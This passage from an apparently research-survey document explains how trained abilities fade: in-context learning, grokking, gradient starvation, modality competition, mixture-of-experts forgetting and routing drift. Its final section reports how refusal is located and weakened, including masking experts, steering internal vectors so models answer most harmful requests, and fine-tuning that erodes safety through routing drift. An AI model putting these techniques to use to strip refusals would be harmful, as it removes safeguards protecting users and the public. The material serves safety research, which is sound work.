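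Suppose every target has length 1 and $\mu = \alpha = 0.1$. The loss is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ if the model learns only in-context learning and $d$ stays at zero, but it is zero if the model learns only CIWL and $a$ is zero. CIWL is the better final solution, but it takes longer to learn because $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ has only 20. In simulations, $a$ rises first, together with $b$ and $c$, and then falls back to zero as $d$ grows. If $\mu$ is zero, both solutions reach zero loss and the model keeps the one it learns faster.

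The equation assumes that CIWL is better in the long run without explaining why, but it led to a useful experiment. In-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, which is harder than matching a query to a fixed label. When Singh and colleagues put an exact copy of the query image in the prompt, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in the larger 12-layer model, although it had not completely faded in that model's comparison run either.

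Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings, including some where the usual explanation cannot apply. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads, the matching heads described above. The paper attributes the change to a trade-off in which memorising fits the training data better but is a more complex solution.

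*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026) presents a theory in which the two solutions are much less distinct. It finds that the general solution is approximately the memorising solution without its more complex terms, so a model that is gradually learning to memorise its training tasks passes close to the general solution on the way. On this account, the ability fades because training is completing a single function, and no separate circuit has to be suppressed. This is compatible with the weight exchanges, which located the change in one particular network, but a fading ability alone therefore doesn't show that a distinct module has lost influence.

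### Grokking, where the general circuit wins

In the experiments above, memorisation displaced a more general method. The reverse happens in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, starts to answer unseen ones correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied this mainly in one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Each network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

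Their explanation starts from the training loss with weight decay,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A memorising circuit has to store each example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows. A circuit that performs the addition already handles new examples and needs nothing extra.

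Suppose the general circuit needs weights of size 20 to reach a certain confidence, while the memorising circuit needs size 10 for a small dataset and 40 for a large one. The penalties are $200\alpha$ for the general circuit and $50\alpha$ or $800\alpha$ for the memorising one, so the memorising circuit has the lower penalty on the small dataset and the general circuit has the lower penalty on the large one. Even on the large dataset, the network memorises first because memorising is quicker to learn. Once both circuits answer the training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further by strengthening the circuit with the lower penalty and weakening the other.

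Varma and colleagues checked the main assumption by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise. These networks needed larger weights to reach a given confidence as the dataset grew, while networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit did not. Results varied a lot between random seeds.

The explanation also implies a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. To test this, the researchers took networks that had learned the general solution and continued training them on a small subset of the same data. When the subset was smaller than the critical size, the networks went back to memorising, and accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero. The strength of weight decay did not change the size at which this happened, as the theory predicts, since $\alpha$ multiplies both penalties equally.

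This reversal, called ungrokking, is a particularly clear example of lost influence. The general circuit still answered every example in the new data correctly, and it lost influence only because the smaller dataset made memorising more efficient. Close to the critical dataset size, networks could end up between memorising and generalising. This happened to at least six of 200 new networks trained on slightly larger datasets, one of which answered 83% of unseen pairs correctly.

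Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because grokking also occurs without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself tends towards efficient circuits, as weight decay does. They also suggest that efficiency explains why regularisation preserved in-context learning in the 2023 experiments.

### When one feature removes the signal for another

A module can also fail to develop because something else already solves the training examples. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. The researchers altered the brightness of cat and dog photographs so that brightness indicated which animal was shown. The network learned to use brightness and largely failed to learn the animals' features, although these were still in every picture.

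*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The usual classification loss causes this. With two classes, the gradient from an example is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.01 once a single feature has made the network 99% confident in the right answer, so every other feature then learns from a signal one-fiftieth as strong.

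The main demonstration used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to classify each digit as below five or not. Colour matched the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. After ordinary training, the network scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the test, so the shapes were learnable.

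Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large outputs raised the test score to 68.4%. The penalty prevents the network from becoming too confident, so examples it already gets right still supply some gradient. The network still used colour but also learned shape. However, the researchers chose the penalty's strength using the test images, which would be impossible without knowing in advance that the colour cue would fail.

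The same method helped with a rare group in a set of celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data, and a network trained to recognise hair colour scored 94.6% on average but 40.4% on its worst group. Adding the penalty raised the worst group's score to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. A starved feature can therefore have little effect on the average score if it matters only for rare inputs.

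As in the early-window account of hidden collapse, the starved module may never have had much influence to lose.

### Competition between images and text

The effect is easier to see in networks with separate branches for different kinds of data. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) analysed a classifier that processes an image and a text separately and then adds the results. They proved that, under simplified assumptions, joint training often develops only one branch for each class, even though either branch would learn to classify most examples if trained alone.

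The winner can depend on the random starting weights. In the early phase, the strength $\Gamma$ with which a branch detects a class's feature changes roughly as

$$\Gamma \leftarrow \Gamma + \eta A\,\Gamma^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \geq 3$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ reflects how strong the feature is in the data. With $q = 3$, growth is proportional to the square of the current strength. If two equally informative branches start at 0.011 and 0.010, the second has only reached about 0.1 when the first reaches 1. A head start of 10% has become a tenfold lead. By then, the leading branch classifies the training examples well, so the loss falls and little gradient remains for the other.

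Huang and colleagues also trained a product classifier on images and text. A network trained only on images had some success with classes such as "fabric" and "business", but the image branch of the joint network, tested by itself, had zero accuracy on them. The joint network was also less accurate than one trained only on text. The two image results come from separate training runs, so they show that the joint network's image branch failed to learn these classes, not that it learned and then lost them.

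Which branch dominates also depends on the task. In *See-Saw Modality Balance*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025) blanked out one input at a time in trained classifiers. Removing the image hurt most in food recognition, removing the text hurt most in hateful-meme detection, and the two mattered about equally on a film dataset. Good overall accuracy can hide this imbalance, according to *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (2026). That study restored the use of both branches by training each one alone before joining them.

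*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) ran a much larger test, training transformers with about 1.5 billion active parameters on text and images together. A model that shared all its weights did worse on both than models trained on only one kind of data, with perplexity 0.272 higher and image loss 0.0537 higher. A model that shared attention but had separate feed-forward layers for text and images did better on both, with perplexity 0.211 lower than the text-only model's and image loss 0.0168 lower than the image-only model's.

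But these figures come from deliberately simple companion data: images of a single colour or strings of repeated letters. With ordinary photographs, perplexity was 0.075 higher than in the text-only model, even with separate feed-forward layers. The separate layers also increased the total parameter count to 2.3 billion, so some of their benefit may come from extra capacity. Every run used the same random seed.

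The same study found that when training on images started late, the model relied on what it had already learned from language and developed its visual abilities less, a pattern the researchers call "vision laziness". As in the load-balancing runs that switched methods midway, an early advantage was hard to reverse.

### Features that fade inside language models

The studies so far used artificial tasks or compared whole branches. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for changes inside three ordinary language models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They used a crosscoder, a small network that learns a shared dictionary of features for several checkpoints. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal vectors that appears in response to a recognisable kind of input, such as plural nouns. Because the dictionary is shared, researchers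 can follow the same feature through training.

For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for a grammatical verb over an ungrammatical one would change if the feature were absent. This is an approximate masking test at the level of features. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total over all the checkpoints compared. These are some of the results for Pythia, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens:

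| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Nouns of several words, especially in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and word fragments tended to fade, while features for broader grammatical categories grew. By the end of training, the "-ans" feature had about 28% of the effect it had at 1 billion tokens. The detector for multi-word nouns mattered at 4 billion tokens but not before or after, a rise and fall much like that of in-context learning in the small models. Pythia's accuracy on this kind of grammar test had passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed roughly level, so it did not reflect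 these later changes.

As BLOOM trained on many languages, shared features gradually replaced some of its features for individual languages. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most important features at the end of training than at the earlier checkpoints. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, perhaps because their rules of agreement are more complex.

These shares measure a feature only relative to itself at other times, so a high share does not mean that the feature is important to the model. They also do not distinguish features that help the correct answer from features that harm it. Bayazit and colleagues examined only the middle layer, so a feature that seems to fade could have moved to another layer. They acknowledge that their hand labelling of the features is partly subjective and that their method of estimating effects does not guarantee a causal relationship.

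### Would large models lose abilities in the same way?

Fading is often an improvement. In grokking, the network is better off without the memorising circuit, and a language model that recognises plural nouns in general has less need for detectors of particular words. Gradient starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training, because ignoring weaker features can keep the network from learning accidental patterns. The training loss does not show whether fading is helpful or harmful. It fell while in-context learning disappeared because in-context learning and the strategy that replaced it gave the same answers on all the training data.

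In these experiments, an established circuit faded only when the training data allowed another solution that was at least as good. The main training runs in *Softmax $\geq$ Linear* (2025) offer no such alternative to in-context learning, because they generate a new classification problem for each of about 410 million prompts, far too many for the model to memorise. Large language models are probably closer to this situation, since much of the text they process depends on names, definitions and facts that appear only in the current document.

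Singh and colleagues did not test large language models. They suggested in 2023 that natural language's large vocabulary and uneven word frequencies might explain why nobody had reported the same loss in such models. Developers also commonly use weight decay, which preserved the ability in the small models. They were more concerned about small language models trained for unusually long, since these have more time to memorise and less capacity for several circuits.

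Grokking may carry over to language models even less directly. Modular addition has one efficient solution that is learned slowly and one inefficient solution that is learned quickly, with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many families of circuits that are learned at different speeds and contribute to different parts of a prediction, so changes should be more gradual. Ungrokking is still a reason to be cautious about later training on narrow data. If the new examples no longer require a general safeguard such as refusal, a simpler circuit could replace it without causing any errors on those examples.

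## Continued training on new data: which experts are kept and which are overwritten

Developers often continue training a finished model on new data, such as another language or a large body of code. In an MoE model, this can change both the experts' weights and the router's choice of experts, so an expert may lose a function. Two studies seem to disagree about this risk. In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) found routers surprisingly robust to a change of data. Hou and Yurtsever found that the rules that balanced the experts best also made the model forget the most.

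### Even loads with and without old data

Thérien and colleagues trained four MoE models with about two billion parameters each, 500 million of them active per token, and a 570-million-parameter dense model for comparison. Two of the MoE models have 31 small routed experts per layer, three of them active, and one shared expert. The other two have eight large experts per layer, one of them active, and no shared expert. In each pair, one model uses an auxiliary loss and the router z-loss, while the other uses Sinkhorn routing, which assigns tokens approximately evenly among experts.

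Each model first trained on 400 billion tokens of English web text and then on 200 billion more, either German web text or code. To limit forgetting, the researchers mixed old English text into the new data, a practice called replay. Replayed text made up 40% of each batch in the German runs and 30% in the code runs. It replaced some of the new text, so every model still trained on 600 billion tokens in total.

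The researchers measured balance by the maximum routing imbalance (MRI), which they define as the largest proportion of tokens that goes to any one expert in a layer:

$$\text{MRI} = \frac{\max_i L_i}{T}$$

The published MRI values are evidently shares of all expert assignments, which would be 3.2% if the 31 experts were used evenly. The values are around 4%, too low to be shares of tokens, because three experts are active for each token and even use would give 9.7%. After the German run with replay, the median layer had an MRI of 4.05% on English text, so its busiest expert received about 26% more than an even share. A model trained on English and German together from the start used its experts less evenly, with an MRI of 4.84%.

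When the data changed, the loads in the models with an auxiliary loss became very uneven, but they recovered within 500 steps, even without replay. The loads under Sinkhorn routing barely changed, although they were less even than the other models' loads after they recovered.

With replay, forgetting was also small. In the model with 31 experts and an auxiliary loss, the loss on English text rose by 0.037 after further training on German and by 0.046 after further training on code. The dense model's loss rose by 0.066 and 0.059, so the router did not make forgetting worse. The MoE model trained further on German reached the same average loss on the two languages, 1.895, as the model trained on both together, and adding German this way took a third as much compute as retraining.

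Without replay, the same MoE model's loss on English rose by 1.055, which raised perplexity from about 14 to 41. The router was robust only in the sense that it still spread English tokens across the experts nearly as evenly as before, in every layer except the first. If a layer had one expert for nouns and one for verbs, and training on German overwrote both, the router could still divide English text evenly between them, even though neither would process it well any more.

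Thérien and colleagues also compared which experts the same English text went to before and after the German run. The old and new routers chose the same experts less often without replay than with it, by 10 to 15 percentage points across all layers, and routing changed most in the early layers. But from the sixth layer on, individual words were about as closely tied to their original experts as before. Changed routing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss of English, and changed weights probably explain much of it. Those weights may not be in the routed experts, because the German run also updated the attention weights and the shared expert.

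### Dead experts when the subject changes

Hou and Yurtsever first studied a change of data in models trained from scratch. Their comparison of bias rules used one such change, from books to code halfway through training, and they also tested two broader starting mixtures. These are the results with 64 experts per layer:

| Data before the switch to code | Dead experts, no balancing | Experts under 25% of fair share, no balancing | Dead experts, auxiliary loss | Dead experts, either bias rule |
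|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books only | 16.3% | 45.4% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Six sources, without GitHub code | 19.9% | 48.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Seven sources, including GitHub code | 23.5% | 56.1% | 0% | 0% |

Layers with fewer experts had a smaller share of dead experts. Without balancing, 9% to 12% were dead with 32 experts per layer and 5% to 7% with 16, even though the same proportion of experts was active for each token. The figures without balancing come from one run each.

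In the unbalanced run that started with books, MaxVio was already 5.08 before the switch to code, compared with 6.08 at the end, so the switch was probably not the main cause of the imbalance. In the last layer, it mostly changed which experts were overloaded and which were neglected, so an expert heavily used on books could become idle on code.

The dead experts hardly worsened these models' performance on code. For models trained on books first, perplexity on code was 3.30 both without balancing and with Hou and Yurtsever's accumulating bias. The researchers did not test these models on the old data, so it is unknown whether the experts that became idle still held useful knowledge of books.

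### Better balance and more forgetting

They did measure forgetting in a second experiment, where they trained the released 6.9-billion-parameter OLMoE model on code alone for 16,500 steps, or about 540 million tokens. Each run used a different balancing rule. The old data is held-out text from the mixture used in the last phase of OLMoE's original training.

| | MaxVio on code | Experts under 25% of fair share | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on old data | MMLU |
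|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on code | | | 2.40 | 5.46 | 0.55 |
| No balancing | 5.83 | 29.1% | 2.19 | 7.23 | 0.50 |
| Auxiliary loss | 4.43 | 1.6% | 2.19 | 7.21 | 0.49 |
| Bias, fixed steps | 1.01 | 0% | 2.19 | 7.36 | 0.46 |
| Bias, accumulated error | 0.90 | 0% | 2.19 | 7.39 | 0.46 |

All four models learned code equally well, but the two with the most even loads forgot slightly more than the other two. Without balancing, training on code raised the loss on old data (the logarithm of perplexity) by 0.28, and the accumulating bias added only 0.02 to that.

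The gap in perplexity on old data grew in longer runs. With twice as much training on code, perplexity was 7.33 without balancing and 7.98 with the accumulating bias. With five times as much, it was 7.53 and 8.19. The two bias rules gave nearly identical results throughout. The researchers ran each setting only once, but they found the same ordering when they first trained the models on the old mixture for 16,500 steps to let the balancing rules settle before the switch. Perplexity on old data was then 6.07 without balancing and 6.28 with either bias rule.

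A stronger auxiliary loss also increased forgetting. Raising its coefficient from 0.01 to 4 lowered MaxVio from 4.43 to 0.23, but perplexity on old data rose from 7.21 to 8.38 and the MMLU score fell from 0.49 to 0.41. Perplexity on code also rose, from 2.19 to 2.29, so some of this damage came from the strong penalty interfering with language modelling in general.

Hou and Yurtsever used no weight decay in this experiment, which may have favoured the unbalanced model, because an expert that received no code kept its old weights exactly. At their learning rate, a typical decay of 0.1 would have shrunk that expert's weights by about 10% in the shortest runs and 40% in the longest. An unbalanced model might then have forgotten more.

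### Overwritten or bypassed?

Hou and Yurtsever conjecture that balancing overwrites experts that specialise in the old data. In the unbalanced run, 29% of the experts received less than a quarter of their fair share of code. Giving them all a fair share would mean moving at least 0.29 × 0.75, or about 22%, of all assignments to them. Many of these experts probably receive little code because they specialise in something else, and training them on the reassigned tokens could replace what they had learned.

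However, a routing bias can also raise perplexity on old text without overwriting anything. Each expert has one bias for all tokens, so a rule that raises a neglected expert's bias to send it more code also favors that expert on an encyclopedia article, where it may displace a better one. The better expert would keep its knowledge but be skipped. Switching off the bias after training can show whether experts were skipped or overwritten, since this should reverse only the skipping.

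In a study of specialisation, Hou and Yurtsever made this comparison for the shortest runs. In one run, switching off the accumulating bias lowered perplexity on old data from 7.39 to 7.20, slightly below the 7.23 of the model trained without balancing. This removed all the extra forgetting, so in this run it came from the biased selection of experts, not overwriting. In the run that had first trained on the old mixture, perplexity fell from 6.28 to 6.14, compared with 6.07 without balancing. About a third of the gap remained, which overwriting could explain.

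Switching off the bias also helped slightly on code, lowering perplexity from 2.19 to 2.17 in the first run. But it made the experts' loads nearly as uneven as in the unbalanced model, which would slow down a model whose experts run on separate machines.

A measure of how much the choice of experts depends on the subject supports the bypassing explanation. The researchers calculated the mutual information between the subject $d$ of a text and the selected expert $e$:

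$$I = H\big(p(e)\big) - \sum_d p(d)\,H\big(p(e \mid d)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all experts are used equally. If two equally common subjects use the experts in the same proportions, $I$ is zero, and if they use entirely separate experts, it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With seven subjects, OLMoE's $I$ was 0.141 before training on code, 0.137 after training without balancing, and 0.074 after training with the accumulating bias. Switching off that bias raised it to 0.111, so more than half of the drop came from the bias's effect on expert selection and the rest from changes in the trained weights.

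Balancing caused almost none of this loss when the training data was varied. After training on the old six-subject mixture, the value was 0.145 with the accumulating bias and 0.146 without balancing. Using the experts evenly is harmful here mainly because the new data covers only one subject. Qiu and colleagues found the same problem with small, uniform balancing batches.

The conjecture has not been tested in the longer runs, where the gap was about four times as large. A simple first check would be to switch off the bias in those runs. A more direct test would be to record how many tokens the bias forced on each expert, then restore the original weights of the experts with the most forced tokens. If overwriting is the cause, this should lower perplexity on old data more than restoring the same number of experts that processed as many tokens but had few forced on them.

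### Why the two studies differ

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Thérien and colleagues used auxiliary losses and Sinkhorn routing, but did not use either of the bias rules that increased forgetting in OLMoE. In Hou and Yurtsever's experiment, the auxiliary loss did not increase forgetting at its usual strength. Thérien and colleagues also did not compare their models with an unbalanced MoE, so they could not have detected extra forgetting caused by balancing.

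Replay, which mixes old text into every batch, is another important difference. Experts that specialise in the old text can then fill part of their load with familiar tokens, so the balancing rule is less likely to send them new ones. Hou and Yurtsever used no replay, so it is unknown how much replay would reduce the extra forgetting.

The change in training data was also larger for the English models. Before training on code, they solved none of the programming problems they were tested on, whereas OLMoE had already learned some code. OLMoE's new dataset was several hundred times smaller than the 200 billion tokens in the main runs of Thérien and colleagues. This may be why its loss on old data rose by about 0.3, compared with 1.055 for the English model that trained on German without replay.

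Finally, the claim of robustness without replay is based on expert load, while the evidence of forgetting is based on how well the model predicts. Both results can be true of the same model, as in the German run without replay. Load measured on new data can be misleading, because an expert that has kept an old function looks underused when the new data doesn't need that function. If training replaces that function with a new one, MaxVio and the dead-expert ratio both improve, and developers would have to test the old function directly to notice the loss.

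### Abrupt and gradual changes of data

How suddenly the new data arrives also affects which experts process it. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) studied this in a three-billion-parameter MoE model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active. The model first trained on 40 billion tokens of web text, then on another 10 billion tokens, a quarter of them mathematics. An abrupt schedule switched from only web text to only mathematics for the last quarter of the steps. A gradual schedule raised the proportion of mathematics steadily from zero to 100% over the last half.

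The abrupt switch caused a sharp spike in the balancing loss, which subsided over about 80 steps. The gradual schedule caused no comparable spike, even when both runs had the same learning rate at every step. The researchers traced the spike to the existing router by measuring

$$I_{\text{load}} = N\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j^2$$

where $p_j$ is expert $j$'s share of the assignments and even use gives 1. Just before the switch, the value was 1.005 on web text but 1.216 on mathematics. The router had learned to spread web text evenly and was still sending mathematics to a smaller group of experts. By the end of training, the value for mathematics had fallen to 1.015, while that for web text had risen to 1.043.

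The researchers then ranked the experts by how much mathematics they processed before and after the change. The abrupt run differed mainly in reshuffling the experts more. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.30 with the abrupt schedule and 0.74 with the gradual one. Both runs ended with nearly even loads, and the proportion of assignments that moved was similar, at 15.6% with the abrupt schedule and 14.0% with the gradual one.

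This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the learning rate stayed constant in the abrupt run and declined in the gradual one. Small changes in load can also alter the rankings once all the loads are almost equal. A change in rank does not show that an expert lost its earlier function, since the researchers did not mask individual experts.

Gradual schedules may also protect old abilities through replay, because they include web text until almost the end. In a dense model trained at a constant learning rate, the abrupt schedule gave a lower loss on mathematics but a substantially higher loss on web text. A dense model has no router, so this trade-off does not depend on which experts process the new data.

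### Changes inside an expert

Even if the same tokens keep going to the same expert, that expert can change internally. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tracked individual neurons inside experts through the training of several open models. They scored each neuron's importance by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

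$$\text{importance}_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(g(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2}$$

For each token $t$, $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $g(t)$ is the routing weight of its expert. The vector $w_i$ contains the neuron's output weights.

Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE's pretraining, the ranking of experts by total importance hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.990. The ranking of neurons changed more, with a correlation of 0.939. These changes accumulated, and the neuron ranking's correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.337.

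Changes in routing could have caused some of this. Zhou and colleagues therefore selected 240 cases in which at most 5% of the load moved between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. In 209 of them, both conditions also held on different text, so the internal changes were not just an accident of the sample. This figure can't be used to estimate how common such changes are, because the researchers selected the 240 cases for this pattern.

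Neurons changed much less after pretraining. The largest change came when the models first trained on example conversations. The neuron correlation for that stage was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open MoE model. In later stages, including training on human preferences, the correlation exceeded 0.997. This suggests that later stages mostly use the existing neurons, but a neuron can remain equally important while its contribution changes direction. The test texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, so they may also have missed changes in neurons that matter mainly for rarer inputs, such as harmful requests.

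A small experiment suggests that experts deliberately trained to specialise can lose that specialisation with further training. In *Expert Collapse and Compositional Failure in Simple Multimodal MoE*, Ticinovic and Han (2026) built a model with one expert for images and one for text. They first trained each expert separately on its own kind of data, and the experts came to specialise in recognisable objects such as cars, though not in attributes such as colour. This structure disappeared when they fine-tuned the model on images and text together. The model's internal representations still separated images from text but no longer grouped inputs by concept.

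Ticinovic and Han attribute the change to expert collapse within layers. The result comes from a setup with only two experts, so it may not apply to models with hundreds, where separate experts could take on the new task. But it is a clear case of training first producing specialisation and later removing it.

### Routing drift in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Routing can also change because developers usually generate responses with one program and train on them with another. The two programs may round numbers differently, and the copy of the model that generates responses may be several updates behind the copy being trained. If the router scores two experts almost equally, either difference can change which one it picks for the same token.

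In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this mismatch between the two copies, which is narrower than routing drift over a whole training run. Only the experts selected by the training copy get a gradient from the response, so an expert that helped to write a successful answer may get no reinforcement for it. The token probabilities may not reveal the problem, because two experts with the same output give the same probabilities even though only the selected one learns.

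The researchers measure the mismatch for a response by comparing each expert's share of the selections in the two copies. In each layer, they halve the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, then they average the results over layers. A score of 0 means that the copies used the experts in the same proportions, and 1 means that they used entirely different experts. The score can miss changes that cancel out. If one token moves from expert A to expert B and another moves from B to A, the two moves add nothing to the score.

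Several methods aim to limit the effects of the mismatch. Rollout Routing Replay makes the training copy reuse the experts selected when the response was written. This removes the mismatch, but an expert gets no gradient if only the current router would have selected it. A related method, PR², predicts how the selections will have changed instead of reusing them exactly. RSPO keeps the current selections and adjusts the weight of each update according to changes in the router's scores. Truncated importance sampling also adjusts the weights, but it uses only token probabilities, not expert selections or router scores.

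Jin, Wang and colleagues' own method discards the responses with the greatest mismatch, usually 8% of them, and leaves the routing of the others alone. They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics problems, with one update for each batch of 2,048 responses:

| Method | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
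| Standard reinforcement learning | 61.2 | 77.7 | 65.2 |
| With routing replay | 63.0 | 74.9 | 65.4 |
| With truncated importance sampling | 66.1 | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| With importance sampling and discarding | 73.9 | 78.5 | 72.4 |

When the researchers split each batch into four successive updates, the later updates used older responses, and standard training reached only 46.3 on ZebraLogic and 50.8 on AIME 2025. When generation and training ran at the same time, discarding raised the average AIME score by 5.5 points over importance sampling alone and 4.5 points over routing replay.

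All these scores are the highest that each run reached at any check, which can make an unstable run look better than it is. They also measure performance on tasks close to the new training data. Even if a method keeps the two copies in agreement, both can drift away from the original model. Both routers could gradually send old inputs to different experts than before while the mismatch stayed at zero.

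*A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) also uses a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and mathematics, and compares the model's routing before and after training. Every training method concentrated the tokens on fewer experts than in the original model, and reinforcement learning had the strongest effect. The standard methods left several times as many experts unselected as the paper's own method, which trains the model on guidance from a version of itself with more active experts.

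These counts come from mathematics benchmarks, so an unselected expert may still be important for other subjects. It won't be overwritten while it receives no tokens, although weight decay could gradually shrink its weights. A balancing rule would send it tokens again, but if the training data were still only mathematics, training on those tokens could overwrite its old function.

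## Safety-trained models: where refusal sits and what fine-tuning does to it

Later training can crowd out a safety module only if the model has one. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of its training, and nothing in that process assigns refusal to a particular part of the model. Refusal could depend on a few experts or neurons, or on small contributions from the whole network. Most studies of safety modules look at refusal because researchers can test it easily by sending harmful requests and counting how many the model answers.

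### Does refusal depend on a few parts?

*SAFEx* (2025) reports that masking 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered the model's refusal rate by 22%. That is a large effect for 0.2% of the experts, but the model kept most of its refusals, so other parts must contribute to refusal too.

Dense models show a similar concentration. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) summarises several studies in which removing 1% to 5% of a model's neurons substantially weakened its safety but had little effect on its general abilities. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights to see which ones carried refusal with them. In both model families tested, most of the refusal came with the feed-forward weights, especially those in layers 8 to 11. These experiments locate the important weights but don't show what they do. A neuron that matters for refusal might recognise harm, produce the refusal,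 or supply information that both steps need.

Other results suggest that refusal is more spread out. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE using steering, which shifts a model's internal vectors in a chosen direction while it runs. When they steered a whole layer's output, the models answered 66% to 94% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's request). Steering with the direction from a single expert's output recovered 78% of this effect on average when they could choose the expert's location freely, and 54% when they had to use the layer and token position that worked best for whole-layer steering.

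The models behind these averages differed widely. At the fixed location, one expert recovered 95% to 100% of the effect in OLMoE but only 1% to 49% in Mixtral. Several experts can carry much the same signal, so a recovery of 78% doesn't mean that one expert holds 78% of the refusal mechanism. The figure comes from the best of many candidates, and it measures what that expert's output contains, whether or not the router would normally use the expert for a harmful request.

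Part of refusal seems to lie outside the experts. A layer's full output also includes its attention output and everything earlier layers have added. At the fixed location, expert-level steering recovered 76% of the full effect without a system prompt but only 46% with prompts that asked for safe behaviour. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts hold the refusal learned in training, while attention handles refusal that follows from instructions in the prompt, but they did not test attention separately.

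They also found that routing is a poor guide to which experts matter. Earlier work had defined "safety experts" as those that the router selects more often for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In GPT-OSS, without a system prompt, steering directions from such experts had an average success rate of 32%, compared with 12% for randomly chosen experts. In Mixtral the figures were 25% and 23%, and in OLMoE 27% and 28%. A router may select an expert more often for harmful requests because the expert detects harm, or just because it handles the subject, and neither means that the expert produces the refusal.

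The evidence conflicts even for a single model, GPT-OSS-20B. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), no single direction removes the model's refusals across a varied set of requests. The most effective direction that left the text coherent changed only 4% of refusals. Marbut and colleagues, however, steered whole layers of the same model and succeeded on 94% of requests without a system prompt. The two studies used different requests and chose their directions differently, so each result may depend on its procedure.

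*SafeStart* (2026) reports that running fewer experts per token to save time makes models less safe, although the method removes experts without regard to their role in refusal. This also suggests that many experts contribute to refusal. Overall, their contributions look uneven and partly redundant. Losing a few important experts could weaken refusal, but losing any single one probably wouldn't remove it.

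### Safety routing drift

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, investigated whether fine-tuning sends harmful requests to different experts. They call this change safety routing drift and define it, for a harmful request $x$, as

$$d(x) = \sum_i p_i(x) \ln \frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x)}$$

where $p_i$ is the router's probability for expert $i$ in the original safety-trained model and $q_i$ is its probability after fine-tuning. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If a router with two experts moves from a split of 90 to 10 to one of 60 to 40, the drift is 0.23. If the split reverses to 10 to 90, the drift is 1.76. Kim and colleagues measured it at the last token of each request.

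Drift can rise even when every token still goes to the same expert. If only one expert is active per token, the router's split between two experts can change from 90–10 to 60–40 without changing which one is selected. The measure also includes every expert in the layer, whether or not refusal depends on it.

The researchers fine-tuned three models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on two kinds of data. The harmless data was 5,500 general instructions with answers, and the harmful data was 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. During training, they gave each model harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and used a separate model to judge the responses. The harmfulness score is the percentage of responses judged unsafe.

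Drift and harmfulness grew throughout training on both kinds of data. The harmful data caused more of both, but even the harmless data made the models noticeably less safe. Across checkpoints, drift and harmfulness were strongly correlated in all three models.

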